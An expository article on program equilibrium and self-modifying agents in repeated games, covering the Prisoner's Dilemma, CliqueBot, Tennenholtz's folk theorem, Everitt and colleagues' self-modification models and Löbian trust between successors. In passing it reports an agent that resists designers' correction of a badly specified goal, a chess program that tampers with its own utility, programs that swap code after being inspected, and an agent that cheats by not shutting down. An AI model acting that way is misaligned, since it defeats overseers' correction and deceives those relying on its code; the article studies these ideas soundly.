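# Self-modifying agents in repeated games: changing strategy after seeing one's rivals, and how rivals anticipate it

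## Games, repetition and programs as players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The standard method is to give every player a strategy, a rule that specifies a move for every situation the player can face, and then check whether any player would gain by switching to a different rule while the others kept theirs. The players can be people, firms, states, animals or computer programs. Programs can read a rival's code before moving and replace their own code after learning something about a rival, and the standard method leaves out both abilities.

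Two programs, A and B, are about to play a single game, and each receives the other's source code. A is written to cooperate if B's code is an exact copy of its own. The two match, so A chooses to cooperate. Before either program moves, a routine outside the code A read replaces B's last line with an instruction to defect. A compared the files correctly, but its prediction that B would cooperate is now wrong.

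Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested a more limited version of this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They had language models write Python programs that received each other's code and then played ten rounds against each other. After each match, the models could look at the rival's program and the results, and write a new program for the next match. Many of the matches used the Prisoner's Dilemma.

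### The Prisoner's Dilemma and equilibrium

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed this kind of puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about two prisoners (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). Two players each choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
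|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives player 1 a higher payoff in both cases, and the same is true for player 2. So two players who each look after their own payoff get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

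A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the rivals' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

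If the game repeats, two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would each get from steady cooperation.

### Playing more than once

In a repeated game, the players play the same game many times, and each can base its next move on everything that has happened so far. A strategy for the repeated game therefore has to give a move for every possible history. This lets players reward or punish each other for earlier moves, such as a defection in the previous round.

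Repetition does not support cooperation if both players know which round is the last. The last round is an ordinary one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, so both defect in it whatever came before. The round before it therefore cannot influence the future, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. (People who play long games of fixed length mostly don't behave like this until the last few rounds, and some theorists take that as a reason to distrust the argument's assumptions about rationality.) Most work on repetition therefore assumes that the players cannot foresee a last round.

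To add up payoffs over endless rounds, game theorists usually use a discount factor, a number d between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each round of delay. With d = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 2.7 now. The discount factor can also represent the probability that another round takes place, with almost no change to the mathematics.

Tit-for-tat, one of two strategies that come up constantly for this game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. It scored highest in both tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for submitted programs around 1980, even though all the entrants in the second had seen the results of the first. Its reputation has since slipped, and in a close re-run of Axelrod's set-up for the twentieth anniversary of his book, it came fourteenth out of fifty.

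Grim trigger is harsher: cooperate as long as everyone has always cooperated, and defect forever once anyone has defected. It is also the easier of the two to analyse. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, work through the sum on exactly the payoffs used here. Suppose both players use grim trigger and nobody has defected yet. A player who goes on cooperating gets

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

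A player who defects now gets 5 once, and then 1 in every later round, because the rival defects from then on and the best reply to that is to defect too:

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, or d ≥ 1/2. So grim trigger sustains cooperation between players who care about the next round at least half as much as about this one. At d = 1/2, both totals are 6. At d = 0.9, cooperating yields 30 and defecting yields 14. The threshold depends on the payoffs; if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 10 instead of 5, d would have to be at least 7/9.

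The sum shows that nobody wants to set off the punishment, but not whether the players would carry it out if somebody did. A Nash equilibrium does not require them to, because it restricts strategies only along the path that play actually takes. It can therefore include a threat that would be foolish to carry out, as long as play never reaches the point where the threat applies. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to be best responses from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

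Grim trigger passes when d is at least 1/2. After a defection, both players defect forever, and neither can do better against a rival who always defects.

Tit-for-tat is generally not subgame perfect. Suppose two players use it and one defects once by accident. In the next round the victim defects in return, while the offender copies the victim's earlier move and cooperates. They then swap roles every round, so from the retaliation onward the victim collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − d²), where d is the discount factor. If the victim cooperated instead of retaliating, both would return to cooperating, which is worth 3/(1 − d) to the victim. This is larger when d is above 2/3, so a patient victim would rather not retaliate.

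Repetition can sustain much more than cooperation. Roughly, the folk theorems show that if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, state a simple version. If a combination of moves pays every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the single game does, then for a high enough d there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players make those moves in every round, under threat of reverting permanently to the worse equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this covers mutual cooperation, but constant defection is also an equilibrium, at every value of d, and so are many mixtures of the two. The folk theorems don't predict which of these equilibria players will settle on.

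### Programs that read each other

Cooperation in repeated games depends on future rounds. In the 1980s a few theorists noticed that it could be an equilibrium even in a single round if the players were programs that could read one another's code.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, took up the economist Ken Binmore's proposal to study players with their own code numbers written on their foreheads. Howard imagined a tournament in which each program received its opponent's code as data but could not tell which individual it was facing or whether the two had met before. Just before the article went to print, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper.

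The obvious strategy in such a tournament is to run the opponent's program and pick the best reply to what it does. If both programs do this, each runs the other running the first, and neither ever finishes. Howard avoided this problem with a program that doesn't try to predict its opponent. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Later designs avoid the problem by either cutting the simulation short or searching for proofs about the rival.

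Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls this program CliqueBot, and it fits in a few lines:

```
CliqueBot(own code, rival's code):
    if rival's code = own code:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Howard used a short BASIC listing to show that a program can check whether its opponent's text matches its own without needing an endless series of copies within copies. The program includes its instructions twice, once as commands and once as quoted data. It then checks that the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks.

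Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the idea its general form. In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other programs' code and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs.

Two copies of CliqueBot are a program equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player therefore gains by switching.

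This does not contradict the earlier finding that defecting is better whatever the rival does, because that finding took the rival's move as given. In a program game the rival's move depends on which program one submits, so a player who swaps CliqueBot for a program that always defects also changes what the other side does. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, distinguish the game between designers, who choose programs, from the game between the programs, which choose moves. The equilibrium is in the designers' game; CliqueBot compares two strings of text without weighing payoffs.

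CliqueBot also does well in a mixed population. In a tournament of five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect, each program plays every other once. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each CliqueBot scores 17 (four games at 3 and five at 1) and each defector scores 9. No program can exploit CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with programs that are certain to cooperate back.

Programs that cooperate only with identical programs can defect against each other over trivial differences in their text. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program games, gave Filan an example in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. If one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate", the two programs defect against each other. A stray space has the same effect. People who want to cooperate by this method therefore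 have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is easy if they can talk but hard if they write complicated software in different years. Howard saw this difficulty and suggested comparing only the part of the code that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest could differ. He also counted any stored data that a program uses as part of the program, so a program that uses its record of past games is no longer a copy of what it was before.

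Tennenholtz's folk theorem is that the payoffs obtainable in program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by some choice of moves, where each may pick its move at random with fixed probabilities. It is individually rational if every player gets at least its threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because a rival can always defect and the best reply then earns 1.

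The proof extends CliqueBot. All players submit the same program, which lists each player's agreed move and a punishment that holds that player to the threat point. The program compares every other player's code with its own. If all the code matches, it makes its agreed move. If one player's code differs, it carries out the punishment for that player. A deviator therefore gets at most the threat-point payoff, which is no better than the agreed payoff.

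The agreement need not be fair. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates at random half the time, player 1 gets 1.5 on average and player 2 gets 4. Both figures are above 1, so some pair of programs makes this unequal agreement an equilibrium, just as another pair supports 3 each. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, with 1 each. As with repetition, the theorem shows which outcomes can be equilibria, but not which of them will occur.

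Cooperation in the program game does not depend on patience. Under grim trigger, a defector gets 5 first and is punished in later rounds, so whether defecting is worthwhile depends on how much those rounds count. CliqueBot punishes a defector in the same move, so the defector never gets the 5 and d drops out of the calculation.

### Code that stays as it was read

That speed comes from an assumption about timing. In Tennenholtz's model, the programmers hand their programs to a computer, which runs them, and no one can change a line in between. The text that CliqueBot compares with its own is therefore the text that produces the rival's move, which is the only reason a match between the two files predicts behaviour.

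The freeze is the moment after which a program can no longer change before it acts. Tennenholtz's proofs require the freeze to come before the programs read each other. With A and B it came afterwards, and B got 5 while A got 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about players whose intentions are fully visible to each other. Even if a player can see that a rival intends to cooperate on certain conditions, it may have no reason to expect the rival to follow through when the rival could gain by dropping that intention. The entry finds conditional strategies more convincing when they are fixed algorithms, and suggests that transparent agents may do better if they can bind themselves irrevocably to a rule than if they decide afresh when they act. Program equilibrium assumes such binding. The matches that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran also included it, since a model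 could rewrite its program as drastically as it liked after a match, but during the match it played the same code that its rival had received.

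## What it means for a player to change its own strategy

A strategy gives a move for every situation a player can face, so a program and the rule for replacing it could together be one larger strategy. In that case, B only seemed to switch strategies when its last line changed after A had read it, and self-modification adds nothing to game theory. We can call this argument the absorption objection.

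### The absorption objection

The argument runs as follows.

1. A strategy can be any rule that takes the history of play and returns a move.
2. A revision rule takes the history of play and returns a program, which is either the current one or a replacement.
3. Every program that the revision rule can install also takes the history and returns a move.
4. So for any history, one can work out which program would be running by then and what move it would make. That is a rule from histories to moves, which makes it a strategy.
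5. Payoffs depend only on the moves.
6. So a player who revises gets exactly what it would have got by following the larger strategy from the start and never revising.

A program might cooperate every round but have a revision rule that installs grim trigger as soon as anyone defects. If the rival defects in round 4, the program cooperates in rounds 1 to 4. Grim trigger then takes over and defects forever because the history contains a defection. A player that had used grim trigger from round 1 would have made the same moves, so the program became grim trigger only in the sense that its code changed. With a discount factor d of 0.9, a rival who defects from the start gets 14 against either player, and a rival who always cooperates gets 30.

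Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give a formal version. They use the word "policy" for what game theorists call a strategy. For each self-modifying action they define a twin that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as a robot pretending to take a soldering iron to its own circuits. They then swap every self-modifying action for its twin and write the changes it would have made into the policy from the beginning. When no self-modifying actions remain, the result is the "effective policy". (They have to assume that this process always ends in a single answer, which rules out endless loops of modification.)

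The next assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy are worth the same to the agent. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because the effective policy would do just as well.

### Where the objection fails

Steps 1 to 4 are hard to dispute. Step 5 is an assumption about the game, and it is false if changing programs reduces a player's payoff. The player that switched to grim trigger would then end up with a lower payoff than the player that started with it, despite making the same moves.

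Step 6 also assumes that the rival responds to the larger strategy. Suppose the rival can read the current program, which always cooperates, but not the revision rule. Its best reply to that program is to defect in every round, and at d = 0.9 it expects to earn 50 by doing so. The rival defects, the revision rule replaces the program with grim trigger, and the rival earns 14 instead of the 30 it could have earned by cooperating. An observer who knows the revision rule can still describe this play with one larger strategy, but the rival was replying only to the current program.

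Sometimes a strategy is revised outside the game being modelled. *RevengeBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems can reconstruct a program from its behaviour, includes a tournament between a player whose code never changes and a coding agent, built on a language model, that sees the results after each round and may rewrite its program. In a model of a single round, the rewriting is not part of either player's strategy, but in a model of the whole tournament, the coding agent is the player and the rewriting is part of what it does. The second model needs an account of how the coding agent decides what to write, which may be much harder to obtain than the code itself.

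A limit on a program's size can also prevent it from containing the whole strategy it is part of. A program that can't store anything about the past has to make the same move in every round, so it can't play grim trigger by itself. But if, after the rival's first defection, something outside the program replaces it with one that always defects, the combined system plays grim trigger.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent cannot choose from all possible policies, even if programs can be of unlimited size. If it could, each policy would have to specify, for every history, which policy to install next. There are always more such specifications than there are policies, so the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. An agent can therefore choose only among policies that have names, such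 as those someone could write as computer code, and some policies have no name.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, accept the objection for one kind of change, switching between update rules, because a learner that does this is still a single procedure that depends on its history. But whether it can learn reliably depends on all the models its revisions could lead to. Their example is a learner that sorts data points using polynomials and may raise the degree whenever that improves its score. Without a cap on the degree, its curves can become so flexible that a good score on limited data is no longer a good guide to performance on new data. They prove that the standard guarantees of learning survive if and only if the whole family of reachable models has bounded capacity, which roughly means bounded flexibility. Anyone predicting a rival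 that revises itself has a similar problem, since the program on display may be only one of many that the rival could run later.

Finally, the objection assumes that the player's goal stays fixed. If the goal can change, "what the player gets" in step 6 has no single meaning, because the same moves can be good by the old goal and bad by the new one.

### What changes, and when

People use "changing strategy" for at least four different things.

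| What happens | What changes | Example in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting within a program | Only the move | Tit-for-tat defects because the rival just defected |
| Replacing the program | The rule that picks moves | A player swaps a program that always defects for CliqueBot |
| Replacing the goal | What counts as a good result | A player that maximised its own payoff starts to maximise the sum of both |
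| Replacement by an owner | Whatever the owner decides | A programmer uploads new code between matches |

Most learning counts as adaptation rather than self-modification. Everitt and colleagues note that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning, which keep updating their estimates of how good each action is, follow a single policy throughout, and that their behaviour changes because the history gets longer. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reserves the term self-modification for changes to the components that govern an agent's own learning and decisions. It lists the reward, the update algorithm and the rule for accepting edits as separate components. An agent could therefore loosen its rule for accepting future edits while keeping its goal and current behaviour, and the change would not show in its play at first.

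A rival that sees only a player's moves also cannot tell whether the player has changed its goal or its program, because every policy perfectly serves some goal. Everitt and colleagues show this with a goal that awards 1 whenever the latest action matches the policy and 0 otherwise.

Whether a change is self-modification or replacement by an owner depends on who counts as the player. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent consists of a fixed model and a part that can change, and the current agent generates its own modifications, so it clearly modifies itself. In the matches that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran, a language model replaced one Python program with another. The model was revising its own strategy if it counts as the player, but was an owner replacing a player if the program does. The question may have no clear answer for an agent that is physically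 part of its surroundings. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) observe that without a clear boundary between agent and environment, it may be impossible to define which changes are changes to the agent.

Timing matters as much as the kind of change. If a player revises its program before its rival reads the code, the rival reads the new version, and the game is an ordinary program game, in which choosing a program is the only decision.

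If a player can revise its strategy after the players read each other's strategies but before they move, it can exploit its rival as B exploited A. If both can do this, neither player's final edit affects the other's, so they are playing the original Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both defect and each gets a payoff of 1.

Revising a strategy after a match affects only later matches, so what the player can learn between matches matters. *RevengeBench* varies this. In one condition the coding agent starts with only the rules of the game and learns from results. In another it also gets a reconstruction of the rival's code based on the rival's behaviour, and in a third it gets the actual code. The third condition shows the most that modelling the rival could help, because if perfect knowledge of the rival doesn't help in some game, there is little point in modelling the rival there. Results from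 earlier matches can also take the place of reading the rival's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that their models' programs inspected the rival's code most in the early matches and less later. The models seemed to be writing programs to counter what the rival had done in previous matches, so reading its code during play was less necessary.

### When an agent keeps its goal

Everitt and colleagues built a model in which an agent chooses, at each step, both what to do in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that doesn't want to modify itself chooses its current policy again. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next goal instead of its next policy, and the next policy is whichever one best serves that goal.

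Whether the agent changes itself for the worse depends on how it values these pairs. Suppose an agent is playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against grim trigger at d = 0.9. Nobody has defected, and the agent's current policy is to cooperate forever. It is about to cooperate and must decide whether to keep this policy or install one that always defects.

What Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent predicts what the new policy will do, and judges the result by its present goal:

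value = payoff now + d × value of what the next policy will do.

Keeping the policy is worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30. Installing constant defection is worth 3 + 0.9 × 14 = 15.6, so the agent keeps its policy.

An ignorant agent predicts the future as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it installs a different one. It therefore values keeping its policy and installing constant defection equally, at 30, and may install constant defection without expecting any difference. A hedonistic agent judges the future by the goal it will have then. It can adopt a goal under which every outcome is worth 5, and it then values its future at 50 however badly it plays. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 permanently, so it no longer needs to win.

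Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic measure, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good, by the original goal, as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof goes one step at a time. Adopting a next policy that would act worse in some possible situation has a lower value, so an agent that chooses optimally doesn't adopt it. The next policy therefore also chooses optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves in essentially the same way.

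This supports Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if one's future self still pursues it. Everitt and colleagues add that this holds only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current goal. They admit that the good performance of such agents is "nearly tautological", since the realistic measure is defined as expected success by the original goal. Realistic agents can also behave in unwelcome ways. One with a badly specified goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it, and may remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected payoff.

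The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later policy may act badly in situations that the agent would reach only by mistake. This gap matters in repeated games because subgame perfection depends on what a player would do after a mistake, and tit-for-tat had problems in those situations.

### Small mistakes that grow

The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. Tětek and colleagues ask what happens if it is only nearly perfect. They scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 per step, so an agent's total payoff is at most 1/(1 − d). Their imperfect optimiser makes choices whose total value, counted from the first step, is within a small amount ε of the best possible.

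Suppose the policy running at step t will lose an amount L from then on. Seen from the first step, discounting shrinks that loss to d^(t−1) × L. The agent's first choice can be off by at most ε, so d^(t−1) × L ≤ ε, which gives

L ≤ ε/d^(t−1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − d). Take ε = 0.01 and d = 0.9, so that the most an agent can get is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. From step 67 the bound allows the agent to lose everything. With d = 0.5, it reaches that point at step 9. An agent with the same margin of error at every step and no ability to modify itself never loses more than ε.

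This happens because heavy discounting gives little weight to losses far in the future, so an agent can install a policy that will be terrible in a hundred steps and still count as almost optimal today.

Other imperfections don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too low a discount factor. With an error of 0.01 in the goal and d = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 at any step, with or without self-modification. Such an agent still chooses the best action according to its own goal, beliefs and discount factor, so it has no reason to install a policy that it judges to be worse.

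These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't say that a typical agent would decline this fast. An agent that really cares so little about the distant future loses almost nothing by its own standards. The decline matters to designers who care about the long run and used discounting only to make the calculations manageable, and to anyone who read the agent's first program and expects the later ones to be nearly as good.

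### When other players react

Both models assume that the world does not respond to the modification itself. In Everitt and colleagues' version, what the agent observes next can depend on its past actions but not on which policy it installed. They call this "mainly a technical assumption" and defend it by arguing that an agent's internals may be sealed off from its environment. The assumption is false in a game between programs that read each other's code.

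Suppose the rival is CliqueBot, which gets a fresh copy of the agent's code before every round, and the agent currently runs a program that always defects. If the agent keeps that program, it gets 1 every round, for a discounted total of 10 at d = 0.9. If it defects this round and installs CliqueBot for the next, it gets 1 now and 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. A realistic agent therefore makes the change. Its goal and its way of valuing the future are the same as before, but it now strictly gains by modifying itself. Such a gain is impossible under Everitt and colleagues' assumption.

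A stray space in the new copy of CliqueBot would put the agent back at 10. CliqueBot's dependence on the exact text also violates Policy Fairness, a condition Demski and colleagues adopted to exclude worlds that punish agents for how they are written, for instance in C++ rather than Python. The absorption objection is stronger when the rival responds only to how a program would behave in every possible situation, provided that the player can choose its larger strategy before the rival looks.

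Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, extend the point to goals. An agent might give itself different preferences for the next period because other players would then respond in ways that serve its present preferences better. Elsewhere, discussing people who have AI agents bargain for them, they recall Thomas Schelling's observation that it can help to leave bargaining to someone with different incentives, and add that the best choice is often someone less desperate for a deal. They raise the idea of agents choosing their own preferences as a question for economists and don't prove anything about it, but the idea shows a limit of the argument for goal preservation. Keeping a goal helps an agent achieve it if changing the goal would affect only the agent's own behaviour, but if rivals treat the agent differently because of its goal, the agent could achieve that goal better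 by changing it.

### Trusting a successor and trusting a rival

In *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, Vladimir Slepnev (2017), who posts as cousin_it, claimed that judging whether a new program for yourself will serve your goals is the same problem as judging what a rival's program will do. Slepnev argued that in both cases an agent needs assurance about another agent as complex as itself, which it therefore can't fully understand, so it might as well use the same code to evaluate a proposed successor and an opponent. If so, any good theory of cooperation between programs would also be a theory of safe self-modification, and neither could be much easier than the other.

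The idea came from a toy model in Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program and asks whether it accepts that one as its successor. The program wins if it says yes to chocolate and every later program in any chain of accepted successors does too. Three simple designs match familiar ways to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with visible code:

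- Refuse every successor. This is safe but useless, like always defecting.
- Accept only an exact copy. This is CliqueBot, and it has the same trouble with stray spaces.
- Accept any program that one can prove to be a winner. This is like working out what the opponent will do, and the program can't accept even itself.

The last failure comes from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. To accept itself, the program would have to prove that every successor it can prove safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, applying that general claim to a successor that refuses chocolate would let the program prove something false. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

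Slepnev gets round this by having a program accept a successor if it can prove that the successor can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself. Losing in one step means refusing chocolate, losing in two means accepting a program that refuses it, and so on. The program accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. Neither can any successor it accepts, so the program can't lose in two steps, and the same reasoning extends to any number of steps. The program trivially accepts itself, since nothing can lose in fewer steps than itself.

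*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) gives another solution to the same puzzle. The program requires only that whenever a successor accepts a further program, a proof that the further program is safe will exist at that time. It doesn't try to prove in advance that all its future proofs will be right. This program also accepts itself. But it rejects a program that looks for a proof that a proof of safety exists, even though such a program ought to be acceptable, and Payor calls the method brittle.

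The logic of coordinating with oneself overlaps with that of coordinating with others. Demski and colleagues define trust to cover both cases: one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other, given the chance. Two moments of a single agent can also fail to coordinate, much as strangers do. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. An agent that decides one situation at a time may press red because it expects its other self to press red.

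In the replies to Slepnev's post, one commenter argued that a creator knows what goal it gave its creation, whereas a stranger can hand over fake source code. Another added that an agent can build its successor inside a simulated environment and inspect it there. Others were less sure that creators have this advantage, because parents have only a hazy idea of their children's goals and, by Löb's theorem, an agent may be able to fully verify only successors weaker than itself. These are good reasons to doubt that inspection is conclusive, but a creator still has better evidence than a stranger does.

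The two problems differ more sharply in their incentives. If player 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a rival, it gains by defecting even when player 1 understands it perfectly. If player 2 is a successor that cares only about player 1's payoff, it cooperates whatever player 1 does, because that raises player 1's payoff from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 5. The only remaining question is whether the successor has the intended goal and will act on it competently. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski also treats cooperation between agents with different values as a further problem, to tackle after self-trust, partly because the folk theorems allow so many bad equilibria.

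Slepnev's claim therefore holds for predicting a program that one can't fully analyse, but not for giving that program a reason to cooperate. Under a proposal in the same discussion, two agents with different goals would agree on the design of a joint successor, build it where both could watch, hand over their resources gradually and then shut down. Neither would have to trust the other's source code, only a program that both had seen being built. Another commenter replied that an agent could still cheat, for example by not shutting down when the other does.

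## Commitment when a program can still be rewritten

A commitment restricts one's own later choices, and it influences a rival only if the rival has reason to believe it will hold. A player who submits CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, seems to have made a commitment, but if the player can still edit the program, the rival has to work out which version will make the move.

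### One game with three timings

Two players submit CliqueBot for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and the programs read each other's code. If neither player can revise their program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.

Now suppose player 2 can edit its program after player 1's program has read it, as happened with A and B. Player 2 can then get 5 instead of 3 by switching to a program that defects. Defecting is better whatever player 1's program does, because that program can't respond to the edit. If player 1 knows this, it expects player 2 to defect and submits a program that defects too, so both get 1.

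The option to edit makes player 2 worse off. It would get 3 if it could not edit, so it should be willing to accept a loss of up to 2 to have the option removed, provided that player 1 sees the removal before choosing a program. A promise not to edit wouldn't help, since player 2 would still gain by breaking it.

In the third version, either player can edit at any time, but every edit triggers a new reading before anyone acts. If player 2 installs a program that defects, player 1's CliqueBot reads the new text, finds a mismatch and defects. Player 2 would then get 1 instead of 3, so it leaves CliqueBot in place and both programs cooperate. This version needs a rule for when to stop, such as having the programs move only after a reading that no edit has followed. If editing instead closed at noon and the last reading took place a minute earlier, a player could install a defecting program in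 that minute and get 5.

Cooperation can therefore survive any amount of freedom to edit, as long as each program reads the version of the other that will act.

### When a rival might notice the switch

Whether a rival reads the final version may be a matter of chance. Let q be the probability that player 1's program notices player 2's switch to defection in time to defect too. By switching, player 2 expects

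5(1 − q) + 1q = 5 − 4q.

An agent that leaves its program alone earns 3, so cooperation holds if 3 ≥ 5 − 4q, or q ≥ 1/2. If nobody reads the edit, q = 0, and if rereading is compulsory, q = 1. Grim trigger led to the same inequality, with the discount factor d in place of q, because in both cases the defector's payoff is a weighted average of 5 and 1. There, d is the weight on the later rounds, which pay the defector 1 each.

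*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) develops a theory of players whose changes of plan may be visible to others. In one example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a firm a small reward r and costs its rival a large penalty p, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm first discusses its decision with its board, and the decision leaks with probability ε. A firm that expects its rival to respond to a leak by suing gets r − εp on average if it sues, and 0 if neither sues. With r = 1 and p = 20, any leak risk above 5% deters both firms.

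Halpern and Pass drop the usual best-response assumption that a player's belief about its rivals stays the same when it switches strategy. They call a player rational if it expects its present strategy to do at least as well as any other, given how it thinks its rivals would react to a switch. One switch may set off others, so the player's belief is about where the switching would end.

Halpern and Pass call their solution concept common counterfactual belief of rationality. It requires that all players are rational and that each player believes the others would still be rational if that player switched strategies. Each must also believe that the others believe the same about their own rivals, and so on without end. They prove that the strategies compatible with this requirement are the ones that survive repeated removal of "minimax dominated" strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if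 some alternative's worst payoff is higher than the strategy's best payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating yields a payoff of at most 3 and defecting yields at least 1, so cooperation is not ruled out. Neither is defection, so the theory allows cooperation but does not predict it. If the players instead believe that switching strategies would not change anyone else's strategies or beliefs, only defection remains, as in the standard analysis.

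The procedure is more decisive in some other games. Halpern and Pass describe one in which two players each name a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and a player who named the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 yields at most 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so nobody names 1. Once 1 is ruled out, naming 2 yields at most 2 and any higher number yields at least 2.5, so 2 is ruled out as well. This continues until only k remains.

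The theory specifies little about how a rival reacts to a switch, except that the reaction must be rational, and it does not model the process of revision. Halpern and Pass considered modelling leaks and responses directly, and they explain in a footnote why they did not. The number of leaks and responses has no limit, so each strategy would be infinitely long, and the model would need probabilities for the leaks. It is also unclear what it means to intend a move if a player may drop the intention after a leak, or after only suspecting that its rival has changed plans.

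Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, used the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments where standard theory predicts that they won't. Their version adds doubt about whether the rival was going to cooperate at all. Let β be the probability that a rival who notices nothing cooperates. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 3β. Defecting is worth 1 if the rival notices and 1 + 4β if it does not. Cooperating is at least as good when

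q ≥ (1 + β)/(4β).

If the rival is certain to cooperate, the threshold is 1/2, as before. If β is 0.5, it rises to 0.75, and if β is below 1/3, even certain detection isn't enough.

Both probabilities are the player's beliefs, and Capraro and Halpern stress that the rival's actual behavior doesn't affect the result. They suggest that people get used to others seeing through them in everyday life and bring this assumption into anonymous experiments. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. When the players are programs, q can depend on when the readings take place, which the designers may be able to arrange and check.

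### What a commitment by code needs

A rival can rely on a program if the rival can read its code, that code is what will run, and nobody can change it between the reading and the move. Models of program games tend to assume these conditions, though any of them can fail in practice. In the set-up that Critch and colleagues use, every program carries a copy of its own source code, which is assumed to be accurate and which the opponent receives under the rules of the game.

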